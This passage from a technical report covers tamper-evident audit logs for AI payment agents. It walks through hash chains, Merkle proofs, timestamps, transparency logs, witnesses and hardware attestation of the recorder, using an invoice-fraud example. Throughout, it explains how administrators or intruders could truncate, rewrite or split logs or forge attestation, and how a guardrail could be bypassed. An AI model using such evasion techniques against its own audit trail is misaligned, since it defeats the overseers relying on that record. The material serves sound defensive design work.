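An agent's log also records the people who supervise the agent. When the head of accounts payable approved the frame maker's invoice at 09:52, the log showed that the request had waited 12 minutes. A year of such entries would show how fast she works and when she takes breaks.

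European law limits this use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring beforehand. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a firm there may need an agreement with its works council before it switches on the approval log.

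The accounting firm should tell employees what the log contains and use it only for investigations and control checks, not performance reviews. Sharif recommends identifying the human operator by a pseudonym or role. A role isn't specific enough to enforce the rule that employees may not approve accounts they registered, because two people can have the same role. A stable pseudonym lets a program check that rule without showing anyone's name, and investigators can look up the person in a separate list if they find a violation.

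## Making deletion and alteration of records detectable

Limiting who may read the log doesn't stop anyone from changing it. An administrator at the accounting firm, an intruder or the firm's management may want to remove the record of the held €48,000 request. The administrator can edit the database but may not have the signing key. An intruder can get the key, but only from the day of the break-in. Management can get everything the firm owns, so a log meant to convince the bicycle maker needs some protection that comes from outside the firm.

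### Append-only storage

Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that cryptography can't prevent deletion, only reveal it afterwards. Preventing it requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Most firms use a database or cloud setting instead of a special disc. The setting prevents accidental changes and deletions, as well as those attempted by ordinary users, but an administrator with enough privileges may be able to switch it off. The bicycle maker receives only a copy of the log and can't tell from it how the firm stored the original.

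### The hash chain

A hash chain puts evidence of tampering into the records themselves. In Sharif's format, every record after the first contains

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(canonical form of record N−1).

The canonical form is necessary because JSON allows the same record to be written in several ways. Two programs may write the amount and the currency in a different order, and the two versions would have different digests. Sharif prescribes RFC 8785, a standard that fixes the order of the fields and the format of numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid JSON's ambiguities by using a binary format, deterministic CBOR.

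This log has three records, with invented and shortened digests:

| Record | Content | `prev_hash` | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a payment of €48,000 | null | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Enforcement point holds the request | 3fa1 | 8c07 |
| 3 | Agent pays €9,600 | 8c07 | d25e |

If the administrator changes "holds" to "allows" in record 2, the digest of that record becomes 61b9. Record 3 still contains the old digest, 8c07, so anyone who recalculates the digests will find that the two don't match.

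He could instead delete record 3, the last one. Records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, because no later record refers to the missing one. For the same reason, he can alter the last record of any chain unnoticed.

He could also rewrite the whole chain. He changes record 2 and writes 61b9 into record 3, which changes the digest of record 3 to e740. Every link then matches again. Calculating a digest requires no secret, so a program could do the same for a million records in minutes.

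An outside anchor exposes both the cut and the rewriting. If the firm sent the digest d25e to the bicycle maker at 10:00, the bicycle maker can later ask for the record with that digest. The administrator can't find it in the shortened log, which ends with 8c07, or in the rewritten one, which ends with e740, and he can't construct a different record with the same digest. A closing record that counts the entries wouldn't expose him, because he could rewrite that too.

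The anchor covers only the records that existed when the firm sent it. If the bicycle maker had last received digest 8c07, just before the agent made the payment, someone could delete record 3 without detection. The interval between anchors determines how much recent history someone can remove undetected. Sharif recommends keeping each session's final digest in a separate append-only system, but a nine-hour session would have no anchor until it ended. The firm should also send digests during the session.

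Business partners can anchor each other's logs with almost no extra work. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange the latest values of their chains, with each machine recording the other's value in its own log. The accounting firm could then rewrite its history without detection only if the bicycle maker rewrote its log too.

### Signatures

Sharif's optional signature adds 64 bytes to a record and covers everything in it except the signature field. Because the record includes `prev_hash`, a signature on record 3 also commits the signer to records 1 and 2. An administrator without the key can no longer rewrite the chain with valid signatures, but can still delete records from the end, because the signatures on the remaining records stay valid.

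He could also get around the signatures, because the draft only requires verifiers to check them "if signatures are present". He could strip them all, recalculate the links and present the result as an unsigned log. To detect this, a verifier has to know in advance that the log should be signed, for example from the contract.

Anyone who holds the key, whether the firm or an intruder, can still sign a new version of last month's log today.

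### Keys that the recorder erases

Schneier and Kelsey's main contribution was a way to protect old entries from an intruder who steals the current key. The recorder starts with a secret key *A*₀ and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it uses the key *A*ⱼ to calculate an authentication code over the latest link in the chain. Only someone with the same key can calculate that code. The recorder then derives the next key,

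*A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", *A*ⱼ),

and erases *A*ⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key *A*₅₀₁. To alter entry 200 he needs *A*₂₀₀, so he would have to reverse the hash function 301 times. He can delete old entries, but he can't replace them or continue the log from an earlier point. The trusted machine can calculate every key from *A*₀, so when it next receives the log, it finds that entries are missing or that there is no valid closing entry. This property is called forward security.

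The recorder has to erase every copy of each old key. A nightly backup of its memory might contain *A*₂₀₀, and the intruder could calculate all the later keys from it. An intruder who arrives after the recorder has written an entry but before it has replaced the key can also alter that one entry.

Anyone who can check these codes can also forge them, because both tasks require the same keys. That is acceptable inside one company but not between opposing parties. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates writing the log from verifying it, so the public can check it too. Neither version stops an operator that planned to cheat from the start, since the accounting firm could keep a copy of its first key.

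### Merkle trees

To check one early record against the latest link of a hash chain, the bicycle maker needs every record in between. In a log of 1,048,576 records of 2 KB each, that could be 2 GB of data, most of it about other customers.

A Merkle tree makes the deletion or alteration of records detectable. The recorder hashes each record, hashes the digests in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single digest, called the root, remains. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes its digest and every digest above it, including the root.

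An inclusion proof shows that a record belongs to the tree with a given root. In a log of four records, the proof for record 3 consists of the digest of record 4 and the joint digest of records 1 and 2. The bicycle maker hashes record 3, combines the result with the digest of record 4, combines that with the joint digest, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one digest.

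A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains every record of a shorter one, unchanged and in the same order. The simplest case is a log that has grown from 524,288 to 1,048,576 records. The old tree is the left half of the new one, so the proof is the single digest of the right half. A reader who kept the old root combines it with this digest and checks that the result is the new root.

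*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives a less tidy example, in which a log grows from 20 to 104 entries. The proof consists of six digests, totalling 192 bytes, for entries 1–16, 17–20, 21–24, 25–32, 33–64 and 65–104. The first two digests combine to give the old root, and all six combine to give the new one. If someone had changed entry 7 in the meantime, no digest for entries 1–16 could produce both roots.

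In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a tree-based log around these two kinds of proof. They treat the logger as untrusted and have auditors challenge it to prove that old events are still present and that the log agrees with its earlier state. According to their slides, the design handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second on 2009 hardware. The proofs work only if someone asks for them. A firm that nobody challenges could rewrite its records and calculate a new root, just as it could with a chain.

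Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees on a very large scale. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue for websites to public logs, and a site's owner can search them for certificates that should not have been issued.

### Trusted timestamps

A timestamping authority can show that a record existed by a given time. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the firm sends the authority only a digest of the record, so the authority never sees the record itself. The authority returns a signed token containing the digest and the time. Sharif's format has an optional field for this token, recommended at trust level L3 and above.

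A token from 12 November exposes a chain that someone rewrote in December, because the new digests can't have a November token. The token does little to expose truncation, because if only the firm holds the token for record 3, it can delete the record and the token together. The firm could also obtain tokens for two versions of the same day's records and decide later which version to show. It therefore has to send each token to someone else soon after receiving it.

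The order of signing and timestamping matters. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) defines one mode for each order. Timestamping the data before signing proves that the data existed by a certain time, much as notarisation does. Timestamping the signature proves that the signature existed by a certain time, so it remains useful after the certificate expires. This suits agents whose certificates last an hour, and it also separates genuine signatures from those made later with a stolen key.

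### Registration with a transparency log

A transparency log is run by a separate party and keeps a public list of what it has signed, which a timestamping authority doesn't have to do. The IETF's general design for this is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Several of the agent specifications adopted it while it was still a draft. In June 2026 the IETF published it as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, together with the receipt format by Steele and colleagues, RFC 9942.

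*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The accounting firm signs a statement, which can be a digest if the content is too large or sensitive to send. The transparency service authenticates the sender, verifies the signature and checks the statement against its registration policy. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The bicycle maker can check the receipt offline. The service must also register its own policies, so an auditor can see which one applied on a given day.

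The receipt doesn't show when the firm signed the statement. Unless the service's policy rules it out, statements may be registered in a different order from the one in which they were signed, so a firm could sign a statement and wait a week to register it. The contract should set a deadline for registration.

SCITT was designed around software supply chains, and its use for agents is less settled. Emirdag's profile for agent records expired in October. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026; version -02, 26 May, expires 27 November) covers only identity events, such as the creation, suspension and revocation of an agent. Hood emphasises that an agent can't forge its own trail, because the platform that issued its identity signs the entries. But that platform also runs the log by default and may be a party to the dispute. The draft leaves the protocol for outside witnesses to a later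 version.

Registering every record separately would be wasteful for a busy firm. Mih (2026), in a first draft from August, proposes that the operator keep its own tree and send only signed checkpoints, which contain the log's size and state, to a witness or a SCITT service. At one checkpoint a minute, the accounting firm would register 1,440 statements a day, no matter how many payments its agents made.

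### Different histories for different readers

An operator that runs its own log can keep two versions of it and show them to different readers, which is known as equivocation or a split view. The accounting firm could show the bicycle maker a log in which the enforcement point held the €48,000 request, and show the regulator one in which the agent never made that request. Each version has its own root and all its proofs are valid, so neither reader can detect the deception alone.

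If the readers know about each other, they can expose it by comparing roots in a single email. In a larger group, witnesses compare them instead. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness requires a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. An honest witness that has signed the version with the held request will never sign the version without it. Readers then reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

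The number of witness signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might collude with the operator. If readers require three signatures out of five, two conflicting histories need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. A single corrupt witness could then allow a split view. If readers require four out of five, at least three witnesses must have signed both histories, so the log can tolerate two corrupt witnesses, but it stalls when two are offline. All readers have to use the same five witnesses, because two groups with entirely separate witnesses could still see different histories.

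The infrastructure for this exists, but a firm has to choose its witnesses carefully. Google's TrustFabric team runs some for development, but transparency.dev warns against relying on them because they may disappear or change their keys without notice.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined several of these protections for agents and measured what each one adds. Their recorder chains the events and groups them into epochs of, for example, 100 events. Each epoch *t* has a Merkle root *M*ₜ, which the recorder links to the previous epoch:

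*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

The recorder publishes the 32-byte value *R*ₜ on a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. If an operator publishes two values for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The event contents stay off the blockchain, each encrypted with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

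The team tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attempts that the verifier detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
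| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90% makes it look weaker than it is, because it missed only the last event, which happened to be one of the ten positions tested. The Merkle tree's 100% somewhat overstates its protection. The tree caught the change because the verifier still had the digests from when the recorder sealed the epoch. An attacker who controlled the whole machine could recalculate those too, and the paper acknowledges that detecting whether an intruder has cut off the end of the log requires copies stored elsewhere.

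Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with all protections and 20 with plain logging, so the protections added about 28. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed an epoch and the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The workloads were mostly synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from a real coding agent showed a similarly small delay.

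Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The team measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. A company that writes two million records a day at a steady pace would spend less than $5 a day on anchoring if it used the cheaper network and epochs of 1,000 events, and an epoch would close about every 43 seconds.

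The paper argues for a blockchain because the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. It acknowledges that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree, but it tested neither. The accounting firm and the bicycle maker already have a contract, so they can name such a service in it. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

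### The "Right to History" kernel

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers, where nobody else keeps a log. Zhang's program PunkGo, which the paper calls a kernel, sits between the agents and the log. It checks whether an agent may perform an action on a given target, deducts an amount for the action from the agent's budget, writes the record and returns a receipt. PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a hash chain because the tree gives much shorter proofs.

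In one test, Zhang bypassed the kernel and altered the third of five events directly in the database. The altered event no longer matched the original root. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof had 14 digests, or 448 bytes, and took 19 milliseconds to produce. The median time per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds.

PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. But each measurement lasted five seconds and began with an empty database, so the log never grew much beyond 2,000 entries. The current version reloads all the stored digests for every new record, so it slows down as the log grows. Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries for this reason.

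PunkGo's threat model excludes a user with full control of the computer, who could stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal machine that user is often the owner, so the log is better at protecting an owner from an agent than at convincing a third party. PunkGo can export signed roots for outside anchoring, but it doesn't yet have a service to send them to.

PunkGo's definition of a complete record is also narrow. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. PunkGo does record requests that it holds for human approval, but an investigator would also want to see the forbidden attempts. When an agent runs a command, the agent itself reports the result to PunkGo. PunkGo checks that the reported digests have the right format, but not that they belong to real files or that the command ran.

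### False and missing records

Like signatures, chains, timestamps and receipts protect a false record as well as a true one. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), John Kelsey said of his own design that cryptographic logs work only if the machine writes true entries to begin with. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only who made a statement, and that an issuer may register some statements and withhold others. Witnesses don't solve this, because they don't examine the log's contents, as transparency.dev notes. A chain or tree also can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder, because the surrounding records still link correctly.

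Frequent anchoring makes it harder to falsify records, because the firm has to commit to them before it knows which will matter. When the bicycle maker received the digest on 12 November, nobody had discovered that €48,000 was missing. If in December the firm inserted a false, backdated record of the finance director's approval, the log would no longer match that digest.

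## Attesting the software that writes the log

Suppose someone at the accounting firm replaces the recorder with a version that leaves out held payments. The log will still have correct links, valid signatures and genuine receipts, because none of these depends on which program wrote the entries. Remote attestation lets the bicycle maker verify which recorder the machine is running.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

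Many documents about agents call any signed statement an attestation. AEGIS's *Attestation and Audit* (2026), a chapter of the AIAM-1 draft, requires an "attestation record" for every policy decision. The enforcement point signs the record with a key that the agent doesn't control and links it to the previous record. The record also gives the name and version of the enforcement software, but the software fills in this field itself, so an altered copy could still enter "aegis-core 0.2.0".

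Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes an open-source governance program whose records are "third-party-attestable". But the design assumes a trusted operator who holds the secret key for the chain's authentication codes, and in the first version only the operator can verify those codes. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists "agent-trace attestation" as a way to govern AI systems in use. The model provider signs each tool call, which protects the call against tampering but doesn't let a third party verify where it came from.

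Kühlewind and Birkholz use "attestation" for proof ranging from a program's signed claim about itself to evidence from hardware. A contract that requires "attested logs" should therefore specify the attestation procedure, or an ordinary signature may satisfy the requirement.

The strict meaning of attestation comes from RFC 9334, which the IETF published in 2023. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the roles and messages that let one party judge whether a machine is in an acceptable state. The RFC is informational and prescribes no data format.

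### The roles in RFC 9334

| Role | In the invoice case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the recorder | Evidence, meaning claims about its own software and configuration |
| Endorser | The chip maker | A certificate for the hardware's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The supplier of the recorder | Digests of the approved versions |
| Verifier | An outside auditor | A comparison of the evidence with the reference values |
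| Verifier owner | The auditor's head of security | The rules for accepting evidence |
| Relying party | The bicycle maker | The decision whether to trust the recorder |

One organisation can take several roles, which is convenient but sometimes makes the attestation worthless. If the accounting firm both publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, it can approve an altered version of its own recorder. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that anyone worried about a compromised verifier have the evidence checked again against independent reference values.

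The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, the accounting firm's machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any customer who asks. In the "background-check" model, the bicycle maker receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The second model suits a customer who distrusts the firm, because the customer chooses the verifier. But it also exposes the evidence to more people, and the evidence can reveal outdated firmware to an attacker.

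### From startup to a verified result

A measurement is a digest of a piece of software, normally taken before the software runs. In an example from RFC 9334, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then measure an application, such as the recorder. An altered bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel, but it can't change its own measurement, because the read-only code has already signed it or stored it where the bootloader can't reach it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust what the manufacturer says about it.

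Many servers store measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. The TPM doesn't inspect any software. Other components send it digests, and it adds each one to a register:

new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ digest).

A program can add to a startup register but can't restore an earlier value without restarting the machine, so malicious software can't erase the measurement taken just before it loaded.

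To check the recorder, the auditor sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce. The auditor checks that a chain of certificates links the signature to the chip maker, that the measurement matches a reference value, and that the nonce is the one just sent. Without the nonce, the firm could save a report from a day when the correct recorder was running and present it after replacing the recorder.

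According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a passing report is evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report after the auditor created the nonce. The software measurement in the report was taken at startup, so it may be weeks old if the machine has been running that long.

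RFC 9334 also allows signed timestamps, but many protected environments have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. This affects the log too, because the accounting firm may control the recorder's clock. Even an attested log therefore needs timestamps from outside the firm to prove when something happened. To show that a report is recent without timestamps, a company with thousands of recorders can have a separate service send the same changing identifier to every recorder and verifier. The verifier then doesn't have to track a nonce for each machine.

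The auditor's signed result can be a yes or no, or a list of facts about the machine. The bicycle maker applies its own rules to that result. It might accept any approved recorder for small payments but require the latest version for large ones.

### Protected execution environments

After a measured startup, an administrator could still read the recorder's memory and copy its signing key. A trusted execution environment is designed to prevent this by having the processor isolate a program or virtual machine from everything else on the server, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer).

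AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect whole virtual machines and encrypt their memory, while Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves isolate a small virtual machine using Amazon's own hypervisor, so anyone who relies on their reports has to trust Amazon. Nvidia's GPU confidential computing extends this protection to the graphics processors that run large models.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying every entry in an agent's action log to an attested environment. It warns that adapting the hardware to language models is difficult because they need a lot of memory, stream their output and can answer the same input differently. The accounting firm can avoid most of these problems by running only the enforcement point and the recorder, both small programs, in the attested environment and keeping the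 model outside it.

### Tying the log's key to the recorder

A log becomes attested when the hardware report identifies the key that signs the records:

1. The recorder starts inside the protected environment, and the hardware measures it.
2. The recorder creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. It requests a report that includes the digest of its public key. Reports from SEV-SNP and TDX have a 64-byte field for data of the program's choice, which fits the 32-byte digest and a 32-byte nonce.
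4. The auditor checks the report.
5. The recorder signs every record with the private key.

Kühlewind and Birkholz let a record contain the evidence, the verifier's result or a reference to either. A reference is enough for most records if the log opens with an entry like this one, which adapts Sharif's format and uses an invented event name:

```json
{
  "record_id": "rec-1300",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-23T08:00:04Z",
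  "action_type": "lifecycle",
  "outcome": "success",
  "action_detail": {
    "event": "recorder_attested",
    "recorder": "payment-recorder 4.2",
    "measurement": "a90d...",
    "public_key_digest": "52f7...",
    "nonce": "c3e1...",
    "nonce_issuer": "outside auditor",
    "report_digest": "0b6e..."
  }
}
```

An investigator who finds a valid signature on a later record can match its key to the attestation report, and the measurement in that report to version 4.2 of the recorder. Someone also has to read the code to check what version 4.2 does. For example, if it can export its private key, someone outside the protected environment could sign records, and the attestation report would look the same.

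A digest doesn't show how a program behaves, which is a problem when the supplier wants to keep the code secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution that binds an audit of the code to the code's digest. The bicycle maker then only has to check that the hardware report contains the digest the auditor approved.

An attested recorder will still sign any false statement it receives. If the agent runtime runs outside the protected environment and sends "limit check passed", the recorder has no way to verify that a check took place. The firm should therefore run the enforcement point in the same environment as the recorder and keep the bank credential there too. RFC 9334 describes using attestation to release a secret only to a machine that has passed it. If the bank released its payment credential this way, an altered enforcement point would never receive it, and the agent would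 have no other route to the bank.

Attestation doesn't stop the firm from running two genuine recorders, sending the held payments to one and showing customers only the log of the other. Both recorders would have valid attestation reports. Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation to address whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log to address whether it existed as claimed.

### Overheads in a working system

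In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built an attested system for agents and measured its overhead. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Users of somebody else's agent normally can't tell whether the promised guardrail ran, so the team put an open-source guardrail inside a Nitro Enclave with a wrapper program that all the agent's messages pass through. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and isn't part of the attested measurement.

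For each response, the enclave produces a report containing the measurement and a digest of the user's input and the agent's answer. A user can calculate the expected measurement from the public code and check the report offline. In tests, verification caught all 10 one-line changes to the guardrail, all 100 alterations to the report and all 100 alterations to the answer. The tests show that the system is put together correctly, but they don't include an attack on the enclave itself.

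| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answer in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answer in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Creating a report | None | 98 ms | Not applicable |
| Verifying a report | None | 5 ms | Not applicable |

Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. The team attributes the increase to encryption and to the proxies that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave. A recorder that exchanges short messages with a bank would carry less traffic than an agent that calls a language model.

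The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server. That is 18.5 times as much, but only about $140 a month. Most of the difference comes from the larger memory, so a firm that already rents a machine of that size would pay little extra.

Private model inference services, such as Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, also use attestation, mainly to assure users that the operator can't read their messages. The same hardware could help with audit logs, but a system built to hide conversations from its operator may not keep a record of them.

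### How often to attest

| Frequency | Time spent on reports | What could pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Once per session | About 0.1 seconds per session | Software or rules loaded later; use of a stolen signing key until the session ends |
| Every hour, with a new key each time | About 2.4 seconds a day | A change that someone reverses before the next report; use of a stolen key for up to an hour |
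| For every consequential action | About 0.1 seconds per action | An attack on the running program that leaves its measurement unchanged |

These times use Jin and colleagues' figure of 98 milliseconds per report. If the hardware measures the recorder only at startup, every report contains that same measurement, however often reports are made. None of them will show that an intruder has exploited a bug in the running recorder. Some operating systems also measure each program as it loads and send the digests to a TPM, so later reports from those systems show newly loaded software.

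Hourly reports leave time for a temporary change. An administrator could restart the machine with an altered recorder at 10:05 and restore the original at 10:50, before the next report at 11:00. The log should contain a new key and a new report after each restart. A TPM's signed reports also include a count of restarts, which the auditor can compare with the log. Even a report for every action leaves a small gap, because the machine's state can change immediately after the hardware signs.

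The main advantage of a report for each action is that it can include the digest of the record, as Jin and colleagues do with each answer. A thief who has copied the recorder's signing key can sign a false record but can't produce the matching hardware report. An accounting firm that pays 200 invoices a day would need about 20 seconds of processing a day to produce these reports. A company with a million actions a day would need about 27 hours. At an assumed 5 KB per report, it would also store 5 GB of reports a day, more than the 4 GB of audit records. Such a company could attest every payment and rely on hourly reports for everything else.

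The payment rules need separate treatment because they change more often than the software. If they are part of the measured image, every revision needs a new reference value. If the enforcement point loads them later, the measurement doesn't show which revision is in use. In that case, the measured program should accept only rules with a valid signature, and the recorder should log their digest each time they load.

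### What an attested log leaves unproved

Like signatures and hash chains, attestation can't correct a false input or recover an event that never reached the recorder. In the case of the missing €48,000, an attested recorder would still have logged the account number from the forged email.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it works correctly. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the content safety guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, but the proof that it ran was also valid for the 46% it missed. The guardrail also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can study it and look for answers that get past it. The team therefore warns against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

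Software that loads after the measurement can undermine the measured program. If the agent in that system could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail. The team suggests letting the developer supply only prompts, which can't run as programs. The risk is greater for an audit log, because an agent that shares the recorder's environment might reach the signing key. The firm should run the recorder in an environment shared only with the enforcement point.

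Attestation often does not cover the model. Jin and colleagues' agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API. The public wrapper code shows which address the agent contacted, and a fixed certificate can establish that the server was genuine, but neither establishes which model produced the answer. To prove that, the provider would have to run the model in an attested environment and publish a digest of its weights.

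Finally, attestation doesn't establish that an action was legitimate. An attested log could prove that the agent made five payments of €9,600 under the right version of the rules, but not that it was allowed to split the invoice. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that workload credentials authenticate "the container and not the content", and Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture doesn't solve the alignment of the model behind the agent.

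A weakness in the connection can also mislead users about which machine they are connected to. In July 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues reported that attacks can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, they tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented such attacks. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. In an audit system, the agent runtime could send confidential events to the wrong recorder. The verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only the keys of registered machines instead of those of every machine from the same manufacturer, as RFC 9334 allows.

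### What attacks on the hardware mean for trust

All of this depends on the hardware keeping its attestation key secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a report for any recorder, including one that never ran, and the verifier will accept it.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reported that it could extract keys from TDX and SEV-SNP environments, as well as attestation keys that can be used to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. It followed WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on SGX that Intel acknowledges could also expose attestation keys.

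The makers consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on this, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for another physical attack, although that one was also outside AMD's threat model.

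Another physical attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers used it to forge attestation on TDX with equipment costing less than $200, while its effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its software. No simple software patch can fix the weakness, and Intel and AMD again placed it outside their threat models.

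Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious cloud host forge reports from SEV-SNP, and AMD issued firmware updates for it. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports two more attacks on SEV-SNP, one of which can fake the signed report if the attacker controls the server's hypervisor and BIOS. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent such attacks, since its purpose is to protect a virtual machine from the company that hosts it.

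The makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters more for audit logs than for many other uses. A customer who rents a protected machine mainly fears outsiders and curious staff at the cloud provider. The bicycle maker fears the accounting firm, and if the recorder runs on a server in the firm's office, the firm has unlimited physical access to it. Attestation from that server still helps rule out tampering by an ordinary administrator or a remote intruder, but it is weak evidence that the firm's management hasn't tampered with the recorder.

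The firm can make its log more convincing by running the recorder at a cloud provider that has no stake in its disputes. To forge a report, the firm would then need help from someone at the provider or a flaw it could exploit remotely. The auditor should accept reports only from registered machines with current firmware, and check whether the maker has revoked any of their keys. Regular anchoring also limits the damage from a stolen attestation key, because a report forged in December can't have a November receipt.

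### Verifying the log years later

Suppose the accounting firm and the bicycle maker are still arguing about a payment in 2031. By then the chip maker's certificates may have expired, and the supplier may have removed version 4.2 of the recorder from its website. The firm has to collect the necessary material while it is still available:

| Item to keep | What it allows an investigator to check |
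|---|---|
| The hardware report and the nonce | What the hardware measured, and in answer to which request |
| The recorder's public key | Whether the attested recorder signed the records |
| The chip maker's certificates and revocation lists from that time | Whether a genuine, unrevoked device signed the report |
| The reference values and the name of their publisher | Which version of the recorder matched the measurement |
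| The verifier's result and acceptance rules | Why the verifier accepted the machine |
| The source code, build tools and finished image | What the recorder did |
| An outside timestamp or receipt for the report | Whether the report existed before a certificate expired or someone stole a key |

The source code is useful to investigators only if they can show that it matches the measurement. A reproducible build lets them do this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical image and therefore the same measurement. Without one, a small difference, such as a date that the compiler inserts into the file, can change the measurement. An outside auditor should repeat the build when the supplier releases each version, since the right compiler may be hard to find years later.

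This archive is small. If the firm attests every hour, a year's 8,760 reports take up about 44 MB at 5 KB each, and twelve recorder images of 500 MB would add 6 GB. Birkholz and colleagues designed their agent-conversation format to fit into RFC 9334 evidence and to preserve the value of records as they pass between custodians. A firm that uses the format still needs to keep the certificates and code.

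An investigator who checks the same evidence in 2031 may also reach a different result, because firmware that the auditor accepted in November 2026 may have a weakness that nobody knew about then. The original result still shows what the firm could reasonably have believed, but the investigator needs a new check to judge how far to trust the log now, and can run one only if someone kept the full evidence. A firm that gives its customers only the verifier's results, to avoid revealing its firmware versions, should deposit the full evidence with the auditor.

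## Weighing attested and unattested logs as evidence

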